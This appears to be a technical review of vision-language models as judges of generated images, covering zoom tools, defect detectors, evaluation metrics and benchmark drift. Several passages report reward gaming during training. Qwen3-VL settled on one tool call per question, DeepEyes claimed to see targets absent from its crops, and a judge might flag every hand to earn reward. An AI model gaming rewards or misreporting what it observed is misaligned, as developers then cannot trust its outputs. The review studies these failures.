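A model can also learn to request crops. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model requests a crop by writing the name of the zoom tool, four box coordinates, a label such as "the object in the center", and the number of the image to crop. Software then returns the crop. According to *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Thyme, a model that writes its own code, can also rotate an image or raise its contrast.

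The model has to learn both how to use the tool and when to use it. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) explains that a model may avoid the tool at first because clumsy early attempts lower its reward. Qwen3-VL models instead drifted towards making exactly one tool call per question, however hard the question was, because one call was enough to earn the rewards for correct answers and sound reasoning. Qwen Team added a reward that compares the number of calls with an expert's estimate of how many the question needs.

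*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these models with Qwen2.5-VL. The next table gives their accuracy on V* and on HR-Bench 8K, which has even larger images. Neither benchmark uses generated images.

| Model | Tool | V* | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 78.5% | 67.9% |
| Pixel Reasoner | Crop | 84.3% | 66.9% |
| DeepEyes | Crop | 85.6% | 72.6% |
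| Thyme | Code | 82.7% | 72.5% |
| Thyme | Switched off | 83.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepEyesV2 | Code and other tools | 82.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepEyesV2 | Switched off | 80.6% | 71.1% |
| Model trained on similar questions without tools | None | 83.2% | 72.5% |

Most of the zooming models beat Qwen2.5-VL, but the tools seem to contribute little. Thyme did about as well with its tools switched off, and a model that had never used a tool did about as well as Thyme. Across all of Guo and colleagues' benchmarks, which also cover charts and mathematics, 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by at least one of the two versions without them, compared with 96% for Thyme.

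Tools also introduced errors. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool on questions about real-world images, the call corrected a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 7.2%. For Thyme, the figures were 2.7% and 6.3%. Some calls added no information. When asked what a glove was made of, one model wrote code that just displayed the original picture again.

### When the model ignores the crop

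A model may request a crop and then answer as if it hadn't seen it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. On V*, they replaced the first crop a model requested with either one that showed the target or a random one that didn't, then checked whether the model claimed to see the target.

| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target |
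|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI, their own model | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes almost always reported the target as visible, whatever the crop showed. CodeV, which was trained with a reward for zooming into the correct region, nearly always reported it as not visible. Learning where to zoom evidently didn't teach CodeV to use what the crop showed.

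When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Its rate of false claims about crops without the target also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that the model learned to answer many training questions from the whole image, so it got its reward whether or not it used the crop.

To fix this, they trained only on questions where the correct crop makes the current model more accurate, and repeated this selection as the model improved. They also added images with the target hidden, where the right response was to say that the question couldn't be answered. The resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 90.1% on V* and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, well above the models in the earlier table. This suggests that zooming can help if the training questions require it.

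A judge trained mostly on images with large, obvious defects could likewise earn its reward without using the crops, and then fail to use them when checking a small hand. A judge biased toward counting five fingers may also do so even in a sharper picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing the background helped, but the models still gave wrong answers most of the time.

### Zooming judges of image quality

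Two judges from January 2026, both trained to imitate human ratings of overall quality, zoom in before they score an image. For *Zoom-IQA*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 7,000 examples in which it either scored a photograph immediately or first requested a crop. They discarded examples where the answer hardly changed when they withheld the image, and used reinforcement learning to teach their judge which regions to inspect.

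In *Q-Probe*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added blur, compression and other damage to small areas of high-resolution images, and six experts rated more than 3,000 of the results.

Both papers compare their judge with VisualQuality-R1, which explains its scores in text but doesn't zoom. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings. The judges' training data differed between the two papers, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.

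| Zooming judge | Test images | With zoom | VisualQuality-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom-IQA | Photographs (KonIQ) | 0.922 | 0.896 |
| Zoom-IQA | Generated images (AGIQA) | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| Q-Probe | Photographs (KonIQ) | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| Q-Probe | High-resolution images with added damage | 0.801 | 0.517 |
| Q-Probe | Generated images (AGIQA) | 0.837 | 0.805 |

The only large gain was on images with added damage, where Q-Probe also had the advantage of training on similar damage. On generated images, Zoom-IQA tied with the judges that don't zoom. Q-Probe did better by rank correlation but worse by linear correlation, 0.813 against 0.843. Even on KonIQ, Zoom-IQA scored below DeQA-Score, which reached 0.941 without reasoning or zooming. The set of generated images dates from 2023 and its ratings cover overall quality, so these results don't show whether zooming helps judges notice extra fingers.

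Zoom-IQA's crops are also large, covering about 36% of the image on average. Enlarging such a crop to the size of the original makes everything 1.7 times as wide, so the woman's finger would still be less than one token wide. The choice of region still mattered, since a version that always cropped the centre reached only 0.876 on KonIQ.

Li, Li and colleagues describe how zooming can cause false alarms. When a judge's training crops showed only damaged areas, the judge learned to associate crops with poor quality and marked down sharp regions too. Its correlation on the high-resolution images was 0.578, compared with 0.801 when the crops also included undamaged areas. A crop can also make the deliberately blurred background of a portrait look like a flaw, because the sharp subject is no longer in view. Some models still overrated pictures with a damaged face when the crop made the damage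 visible, and a closer look won't fix this failure to penalise a defect.

### Calling detectors and text readers

Benchmarks and rewards for generated images more often use tools in a fixed order, with no judge deciding when to call them. *GIR-Bench* (2025) locates objects with a vision-language model and reads text with PPOCR v5, keeping only text recognised with a confidence above 0.5. This threshold removes unreliable readings, but it may also remove the most malformed letters from the check.

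Specialised tools can provide a useful second opinion because they don't necessarily share a judge's weaknesses. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with generating several images and picking the best. It reports that when a vision-language model did the picking, a vision-language judge passed many wrong images among that model's choices, which hid much of a gap that people could see. A second judge from a different model family made the same mistake. The detector-based judge, however, gave uneven results on prompts with colours, whichever of two colour classifiers it used.

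*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) scores images with a program instead of a learned model. Its prompts describe synthetic scenes, and the program checks the pixels of the generated image against each requirement. Learned expectations about dogs or hands don't influence the scores, but the program can only check what its developers can define exactly, so it is unsuitable for judging whether a hand in a realistic picture is well formed.

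Speed also matters when a judge scores every image in a training run, and a judge that zooms needs at least two passes. *WeLM-Image* builds a judge that compares images in pairs, then trains a second one to reproduce its conclusions from a single image in one pass. Its aesthetic reward also includes a separately trained detector for deformed content.

### Knowing when and where to crop

A judge that controls its own zoom has to detect a possible defect before it looks closer. In SalArt-VQA, GPT-5.4 flagged few defects, so it would probably rarely zoom in. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every defective image but often chose the wrong region, so its zoom could easily miss the defect.

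*LookWise* (2026) points out that cropping every image wastes computation on easy ones and can add misleading local detail. It treats a crop as useful only if the model's confidence rises afterward. This could backfire for a judge, because a model that is certain a six-fingered hand has five fingers may become even more certain after a closer look.

Crops also remove context. A crop of one red mug doesn't show that there are four, and a crop of a hand may not show whose hand it is. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found that their method helped least with questions about counts and relations, which they attribute to its use of a single region. Giving the judge the whole image along with the crop avoids some of this, but the judge still has to combine the two.

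To check whether a judge uses its crops, a developer can adapt Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' test. When the judge requests a crop of the six-fingered hand, the software returns the same hand redrawn with five fingers. If the judge's description and score stay the same, the crop is using extra compute without affecting the verdict.

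## Can a judge be prompted or trained to notice defects?

Developers can also change the judge instead of the image, by rewriting its instruction, showing it labelled examples, or training it on images in which people have marked the defects. Hong and colleagues tuned only the wording of one question for ArtifactReward, while HandEval and TextPecker retrained models on malformed hands and letters. Three larger projects cover many more kinds of defect.

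All three raise recall, but a judge can do that just by flagging more images of every kind. The judge's *margin*, defined as recall + specificity − 1, helps distinguish better detection from a lower threshold. The same quantity earlier determined how well a judge separates two generators. The margin is 0 for a judge that flags every image, no images or a random selection, and 1 for a perfect judge.

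### Ten labelled examples in the instruction

The system in *ArtifactLens*, from February 2026, looks for malformed human anatomy and doesn't change the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. A separate call to the model, a "specialist", checks for each kind of defect, such as a deformed hand or an extra arm. It sees the whole image and crops around the relevant parts.
2. For each new image, a program retrieves ten similar images with human labels and adds them to the instruction. They come in pairs that look alike, except that one image has the defect.
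3. A language model writes candidate instructions, a program scores them on labelled images, and the language model writes new ones based on the scores.
4. The system flags the image if any specialist flags any crop.

In the third step with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% of the automatically written instructions unexpectedly told the judge to flag a defect only when it was very confident, and none favoured recall. The team then asked for instructions with confidence thresholds drawn at random between 0% and 100%. After this change, 74% favoured recall, with phrases such as "When in doubt, you MUST flag", and average F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.780.

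The team also tested a single call without specialists, which separates the effect of the instruction from that of the crops. The table gives F1 on human anatomy in MagicBench, one of five datasets in the study.

| Model | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Labelled examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.579 | 0.767 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GPT-4o | 0.173 | 0.252 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
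| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.389 | 0.712 | 0.558 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.632 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.449 | 0.549 |

Examples helped GPT-4o far more than a better instruction did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from the instruction. Adding the specialists and crops raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 0.834 to 0.849, but GPT-4o's from 0.742 to 0.817. The examples add computation because every call has to process eleven images instead of one, which would matter in a training run that scores a million images.

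### How much of the gain is a lower threshold?

A judge can get a high F1 by over-flagging when most test images are defective. If a share p of the images has a defect, a judge that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). In the five datasets, p is between 65% and 71%, so a judge that flags everything would average an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.817 for the best version of ArtifactLens.

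The next table adds specificity, estimated from the published precision and recall using an average defect rate of 68%. HADM and MagicAssessor are detectors that other teams trained on at least tens of thousands of labelled images.

| Judge | F1 | Recall | Estimated specificity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every image | 0.81 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instruction | 0.560 | 43.5% | 80% | 0.23 |
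| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ArtifactLens | 0.817 | 90.6% | 39% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, plain instruction | 0.217 | 13.5% | 93% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, ArtifactLens | 0.802 | 86.5% | 45% | 0.31 |
| HADM | 0.758 | 75.9% | 53% | 0.29 |
| MagicAssessor | 0.754 | 72.0% | 64% | 0.36 |

These specificities are rough because they combine averages over five datasets, and they would be higher if the test sets contained more defect-free images than the listed rates imply. Differences of a few hundredths in the margin mean little, but GPT-4o clearly improved, from almost no ability to separate the images to about the level of the trained detectors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less than you would expect from its F1, because it caught twice as many defects but also wrongly flagged about three times as many defect-free images.

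The team's claim that a few hundred labels are enough needs the same caution. With 400 labelled images instead of up to 5,000, F1 fell to 0.744, which they describe as a loss of only 9%, but flagging everything would score higher. A judge with that F1 may still be useful if its precision is high, but F1 alone doesn't show whether it is.

### Training on 340,000 labelled images

For *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), human annotators labelled 343,269 images from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3, Midjourney and other generators, and found defects in about half of them. Of the defective images, 62% had malformed people, 37% had objects that overlapped or fitted together impossibly, and smaller shares had malformed objects or animals.

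The labelling rules limit what a judge can learn from this collection. Annotators marked only defects they could identify within three seconds and ignored errors in text. A model trained on these labels learns to treat misspelled text, such as the sign reading COFEE, as normal.

The team trained their judge, MagicAssessor, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. It first learned from about 1,300 written explanations, which GPT-4o composed from human descriptions of the defects. Reinforcement learning then applied GRPO to the judge's written answers instead of a generator's images. The reward is

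8 × format + 4 × verdict + 2 × defect group + 1 × specific defect,

where each term is between 0 and 1. A separate language model checks whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer, and the reward drops to 0 if it doesn't. For the six-fingered hand, a complete and correct answer earns 15 points. A neatly formatted "normal" earns 8.

The choice of training images mattered as much as the reward. Generators often malform hands, so a collection of generated images contains few well-formed hands. A judge trained on such a collection could learn to mark every visible hand as a defect, which would earn high rewards without inspecting the fingers. The team therefore added extra images of well-formed hands. They also filled half of each training batch with normal images and divided the other half equally among the four main groups of defects, so that common anatomical errors wouldn't crowd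 out the other defects.

The table compares MagicAssessor with general models and with versions of itself that lack one of these measures. The specificities can be calculated from the published precision and recall because the test set has almost equal numbers of normal and defective images.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 37% | 0.656 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.8% | 50% | 0.617 |
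| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.0% | 73% | 0.440 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 81% | 0.422 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.2% | 89% | 0.213 |
| MagicAssessor | 63.8% | 82% | 0.700 |
| MagicAssessor without balanced batches | 96.5% | 16% | 0.687 |
| MagicAssessor without extra correct hands | 59.4% | 83% | 0.671 |
| Ordinary supervised training on the full set | 69.4% | 73% | 0.707 |

MagicAssessor's margin is 0.45, compared with 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matches GPT-4o's specificity and finds twice as many defects. Without balanced batches, the judge flagged almost everything, but its F1 hardly changed.

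Leaving out the extra hand images lowered the judge's recall on human anatomy from 0.618 to 0.562 but barely changed its precision (0.896 with the images, 0.901 without). The images evidently helped the judge find bad hands, but these figures don't show that they prevented false alarms. Wang, Hu and colleagues, who report the figures, write that leaving the images out lowers precision, which would fit a judge that flags good hands as well as bad ones but doesn't match their results.

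Reinforcement learning helped mainly with naming the kind of defect, where average F1 over the four main groups was 0.53, against 0.43 for ordinary supervised training. On the yes/no question, supervised training did about as well.

### A judge that lists each defect

A developer who wants to repair an image or train a generator also needs to know what is wrong and where. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list every defect it finds, each with a box, a type, a reason and an importance from 1 to 100. For the woman with the cup, the list might contain a box around her hand, the type "artifact", the reason "six fingers" and an importance of 60. Defects that contradict the prompt get the type "misalignment". An image without defects gets an empty list.

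The training data consist of 30,096 images from four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Z-Image-Turbo. People drew the boxes and wrote short descriptions, which Gemini 3 Pro expanded into reasoning and importance scores. Two people rated 500 defects on the same five-level scale without seeing Gemini's scores. They matched Gemini's score for 65% and came within one level for 97%.

The judge is Qwen3-VL with only 4 billion parameters. The next table shows its results on malformed content. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the human box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

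| Judge | F1, defective or not | Images without artifacts that pass | F1 for correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.736 | 11.8% | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.733 | 7.6% | 0.200 |
| Trained judge, supervised stage | 0.776 | 69.7% | 0.255 |
| Trained judge, after reinforcement learning | 0.772 | 56.0% | 0.263 |
| People who labelled the images again | 0.792 | 77.4% | 0.278 |

GPT-5.4 flagged almost nothing in SalArt-VQA, but here, when it was given definitions of each kind of defect and asked to list all of them, it reported artifacts in 88% of the images that had none. The instruction probably explains most of the change, although the two sets of images also differ. The model was not a useful judge in either setting. About 59% of the images in the collection contain artifacts, so a judge that flagged every image would get an F1 of about 0.74, the same as both commercial models.

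People agreed rather poorly on the boxes, with an F1 of 0.278. The trained judge comes close to that figure, which reflects the difficulty of drawing a box around a subtle flaw as much as the judge's ability.

Reinforcement learning made the boxes slightly better and the false alarms considerably worse, and the reward for locating defects is a likely reason. It gives 0.3 for correctly returning an empty list and −0.3 for a false alarm, but −0.8 for missing every defect in an image. Suppose a correct report earns 0.4. Reporting a defect then earns 1.2 more than returning an empty list if the defect is real and 0.6 less if it isn't, so reporting raises the expected reward whenever the judge's estimated probability of a defect is above one third.

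### From a list of defects to a reward

MagicAssessor hasn't served as a reward in its own paper, which leaves that to future work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did use their judge to train generators. A separate model, UnifiedReward-2.0, scores the whole image, and the list of defects lowers the reward only at the positions inside a box. For malformed parts, the deduction is

0.5 × standard deviation of the group's scores × importance / 100.

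Misalignments use a factor of 0.05, because their boxes are about ten times as large on average.

If the eight images for one prompt have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, a sixth finger with importance 60 lowers the score at the hand by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 0.3 standard deviations, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. An image that scores one standard deviation above the group's mean would still have an advantage of roughly 0.7 at the malformed hand, instead of 1. Training would make that hand more likely, though less strongly than the rest of the picture. A defect with the maximum importance lowers the score by only half a standard deviation.

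The published results are encouraging but indirect. After 500 steps of training FLUX.1, a detector of synthetic images gave the new images a 22.8% average probability of being real, up from 21.1% for the original generator. Training on UnifiedReward-2.0 alone lowered the figure to 14.9%, because the pictures came to look more like illustrations. Four other automatic measures rose by 0.1% to 3.4%. With Qwen-Image as the generator, estimated realism rose from 23.0% to 23.7%, while one measure of prompt match fell slightly.

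Zhang, Yu and colleagues didn't count malformed hands before and after training, and no people rated the trained generators' images. They also compared three penalty settings on the evaluation prompts and reported the best, which slightly favours their method.

In a simpler use of the lists, the team gave each one to GPT-Image-1.5, an image editor, and asked it to repair the picture. Two human raters compared the result with an edit based only on the original prompt. They preferred the repair guided by the list for 10.3% of 873 images and the other edit for 2.8%, and saw no difference in the remaining 87%.

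### New generators and new kinds of defect

Labels go out of date when generators improve, so a trained judge has to work on images unlike those it learned from. *ArtifactLens* tested four existing detectors on all five datasets. The table gives F1 scores, and a star marks a detector's result on the dataset its developers built it for.

| Judge | AIGC-HA | HAD | AbHuman | MagicBench | SynArtifact |
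|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicAssessor | 0.702 | 0.814 | 0.738 | 0.754* | 0.778 |
| HADM | 0.611 | 0.865* | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.773 |
| AHD | 0.791* | 0.537 | 0.791 | 0.581 | 0.645 |
| DiffDoctor | 0.372 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| Flags every image | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

AHD, which was trained on photographs with body parts removed, performs much worse on three of the four other datasets. Performance drops less for HADM and MagicAssessor. MagicAssessor does worse on its own dataset than HADM does, perhaps because it also had to learn about animals and objects.

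The comparison favours ArtifactLens, because its examples and instructions come from the training part of each dataset. MagicAssessor, HADM and AHD were each tested on four datasets they had not been trained on, and DiffDoctor on all five. On their own datasets, HADM and AHD both beat the Gemini 2.5 Pro version of ArtifactLens. The result therefore shows that re-adapting a general model with new labels takes less effort than retraining a detector, which is useful when generators change every few months, but not that the adapted model transfers to other datasets.

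Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested their judge, without further training, on RichHF-18K, a collection of images from older generators. The judge found 70% of the images with artifacts and 50% of those that contradicted the prompt. But precision was above 95% for every method, so nearly all of the images must be defective, and the test is a poor measure of false alarms.

Transfer to new kinds of defect looks weaker. With labels for each kind, the prompting method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 0.488 to 0.676 on malformed animals and from 0.456 to 0.531 on impossible interactions between objects, but only from 0.401 to 0.403 on malformed objects (the paper lists a gain of 0.076, which doesn't match these scores). MagicAssessor, trained on about 35,000 images with malformed objects, reached only 0.348 on them, and two thirds of its flags were wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the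 variety of objects. Neither better prompting nor more labels has yet produced a dependable judge of malformed objects, such as a chair with a leg that ends in mid-air.

### Could the model see the defects all along?

*ArtifactLens* argues that general models already have the knowledge they need to notice defects, and that the right instructions bring it out. The evidence for this is good for GPT-4o. Ten examples per image and a better instruction raised its margin from 0.07 to 0.31 without changing its weights, so its visual tokens must have held details that it hadn't been using. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the gain seems to come from a greater tendency to flag defects.

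Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained only the language side of Qwen3-VL and kept the vision encoder fixed. Their judge did nearly as well as people, which would have been impossible if the encoder had discarded the defects. When they trained the encoder as well, the F1 for correct boxes fell from 0.255 to 0.203. They attribute the drop to the size of the dataset.

Part of the improvement may come from learning what a particular group of annotators calls a defect. Ten people checked 600 images from three of the datasets for deformed hands, and their majority vote reached a recall of 62% and an F1 of 0.70 against the official labels. The best of the adapted models scored higher, probably because the examples taught them each dataset's conventions for labeling small, blurred or half-hidden hands, on which the ten people disagreed among themselves. The models are unlikely to have been better than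 ten people at recognizing deformed hands.

Small models gain less from examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 1% of the defective images with a plain instruction and 38% with the full ArtifactLens system. MagicAssessor, which started from the same model, flagged 72% after training on the labelled images. The difference could come from the language model learning to read detail in the existing tokens, or from a retrained encoder preserving detail that was previously lost. *MagicMirror* doesn't report whether the encoder changed, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

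## Are newer judges free of these failures?

Instead of adapting a judge, developers can switch to a newer model. Figures from different studies don't show how much this helps, because the images and instructions change along with the model. A fair comparison either runs successive judges on the same test or uses one judge to score images from successive generators.

Newer judges are not necessarily free of these failures. GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in SalArt-VQA, flagged less than 5% of the obviously defective images.

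### Lines, circles and squares

BlindTest measures basic vision on simple drawings, not generated images. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) wrote programs to draw lines and shapes, then asked models questions about the drawings that people should always get right. Four leading models of the time averaged 58.1%, compared with 24% for guessing. The table shows the results for two successive versions of Claude.

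| Task | Guessing | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50% | 86% | 91% |
| Name the letter inside a red oval | 6% | 72% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 65% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 36% | 74% |
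| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 31% | 58% |
| Average | 24% | 46% | 78% |

One new version closed more than half the gap to a perfect score. Google's models also improved, from 58.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before answering did no better, at 71.6%.

The latest scores on Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a leaderboard that collects benchmark results, date from April 2026 and cover only small models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.3% and its successor Qwen3-VL-8B 61.9%, while InternVL3-8B scored 42.0% and InternVL3.5-8B 45.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored 40.2%. Another page of the same site, Wizwand's *visual logic*, gives Qwen3-VL-8B 66.8%, so the test conditions evidently vary and the small gain for InternVL may mean nothing. All of these models scored well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2024 result,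 which matters because developers often use small open models as reward models.

In the original study, most models struggled mainly with shapes that overlapped or lay close together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted all the circles correctly when they were farther apart. Fingers are usually close together, so results on the crowded drawings are probably the better guide to how well a model will count them. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had a strong prior toward five circles, as in the Olympic logo. When it miscounted a picture of more than five, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time.

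### Choosing between two generated images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested older and newer models as judges of generated images. The text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images. Three professional annotators compared the images in each pair, and the team discarded pairs without a clear preference. On the remaining pairs, the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. The next table shows how often each judge's choice matched the human one.

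| Older judge | Accuracy | Newer judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.1% | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |

Every newer judge did better, by 4 to 10 percentage points, but Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge in the test, still disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks still use for scoring, was only 10 points better than guessing.

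These pairs are harder than average. Before annotation, nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the team removed the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This filter may also favour some of the newer judges. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were among the nine, so the filter kept pairs that were hard for them. Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models were not, so their lead may be slightly too large. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 doesn't have this problem.

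All the leading judges did worse when both images came from the same generator, probably because such images differ in smaller ways. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from one. For GPT-5, the figures were 75.6% and 66.8%. Reinforcement learning compares images from a single generator, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for rewards.

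Asking a judge several times hardly helps. Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts improved the GPT and Gemini models by only about one percentage point, averaged over all four parts of the benchmark, and didn't improve Qwen3-VL at all. Voting would have removed many of the errors if they were mostly random, so the judge seems to make most of them every time.

These accuracies cover overall preference, which depends on things like composition, text and how well the image follows the prompt. They don't show which defects the newer judges still miss.

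*GenArena* offers little evidence on whether newer judges are better than older ones at judging newly generated images. For that task, Li, Qu and colleagues list three small open models and two judges fine-tuned on human preferences, but no GPT or Gemini model. The fine-tuned judges did best. VisionReward, from 2024, agreed with people 66.4% of the time, while the three newer general models agreed with people only 54.7% to 61.9% of the time, even when they compared images directly.

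*GenArena* tests successive models on edited images. With single-image scoring, accuracy rose from 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 58.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 70.5% for GPT-4.1 to 75.5% for GPT-5. Switching to pairwise comparison made a bigger difference than either new generation of models, raising Qwen3-VL-8B to 83.7%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it can declare a tie. On pairs where people saw a clear winner, the judge tested by Li, Qu and colleagues was 83.9% accurate when it had to pick an image and 54.9% accurate when it could declare a tie, which it did for nearly 40% of the pairs. Guessing on those ties would have raised its accuracy only to about 74%, so it must have had some information about differences between images it had called tied.

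None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the newest models are better judges. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing them directly. In 2024, GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established vision benchmarks but scored lower on BlindTest, with 50.2% to Gemini's 58.5%.

### A fixed judge and better generators

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a widely used benchmark with 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, allows the reverse comparison. An object detector finds the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program compares the positions of the boxes the detector draws around them. This judge hasn't changed since 2023, when its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images.

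In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was still true. They generated images for all the prompts with eight generators, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. The table gives the share of images that people accepted and the share that the detector-based judge accepted. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | People | GenEval's judge | Calculated for a judge that is right 83% of the time |
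|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.1% | 62.9% | 65% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 78% |

The judge's scores were about right for the oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The judge ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people accepted more of Gemini's images than any other generator's. Papers often claim progress on GenEval from gains of two or three points, which are much smaller than the 17.7-point error.

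The judge's main problem here is that it flags errors in correct images, rather than missing real ones. In one example, it mistook a toothbrush, correctly placed in the sky, for a bird. It also tends to reject correct images of a suitcase under a table, because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

Kamath and colleagues explain the growing gap by *benchmark drift*. The detector learned from a collection of photographs called COCO, and the images that generators produce have moved away from what it learned. However, the gap would also have grown if the judge had made errors at a constant rate. If a is the share of images that are correct, s the judge's specificity and r its recall, the share it accepts is

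a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − r).

The last column of the table sets both s and r to 83%, the agreement from 2023. For a weak generator, the correct images the judge rejects roughly cancel out the wrong ones it accepts. A strong generator produces few wrong images, so the false rejections dominate and the score is too low. This calculation comes within four points of every published score, so much of the drift may be due to better generators rather than a less accurate judge.

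Error rates that stay the same across generators don't fully explain the judge's scores. People rated FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 medium about equally, but the judge accepted 7 percentage points fewer of FLUX.1's images. The judge must therefore have particular trouble with some generators' images, as Kamath and colleagues argue.

A later check points the same way. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images that GenEval's judge had rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them, or 84%. No people checked these images, so GPT-5.5 may have missed errors in some of them. But if 95% of a generator's images are correct, a judge that is right 83% of the time would produce a similar result, with about 80% of its rejections being false. Researchers still use the old detector, for example in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*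 (2026).

### Fewer and subtler defects

Better generators also make the remaining defects harder for a judge to find. In a hypothetical example, a judge catches 90% of coarse defects, such as an extra leg, and 30% of subtle ones, such as two fused fingers. It also flags 5% of images with no defects. Each generator produces 1,000 images.

| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a coarse defect | 80 | 4 |
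| Images with a subtle defect | 20 | 16 |
| Recall | 78% | 42% |
| Images flagged | 123 | 57 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 15% |

The judge is the same in both columns, but its recall falls by almost half because the defects it is good at finding have nearly disappeared. The share of its flags that are correct also falls, as it does for any judge when defects become rarer. Its flags understate the generator's improvement, because the number of defective images falls to a fifth while the number of flagged images falls only to almost half.

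Kamath and colleagues observed this kind of decline in vision-language judges. They used Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, released between August 2024 and September 2025, to compute VQAScore for images from all eight generators. Each model's scores agreed well with human labels for generators older than the model, and progressively less well for newer ones. The study doesn't separate the possible causes, such as subtler errors and images unlike the model's training data.

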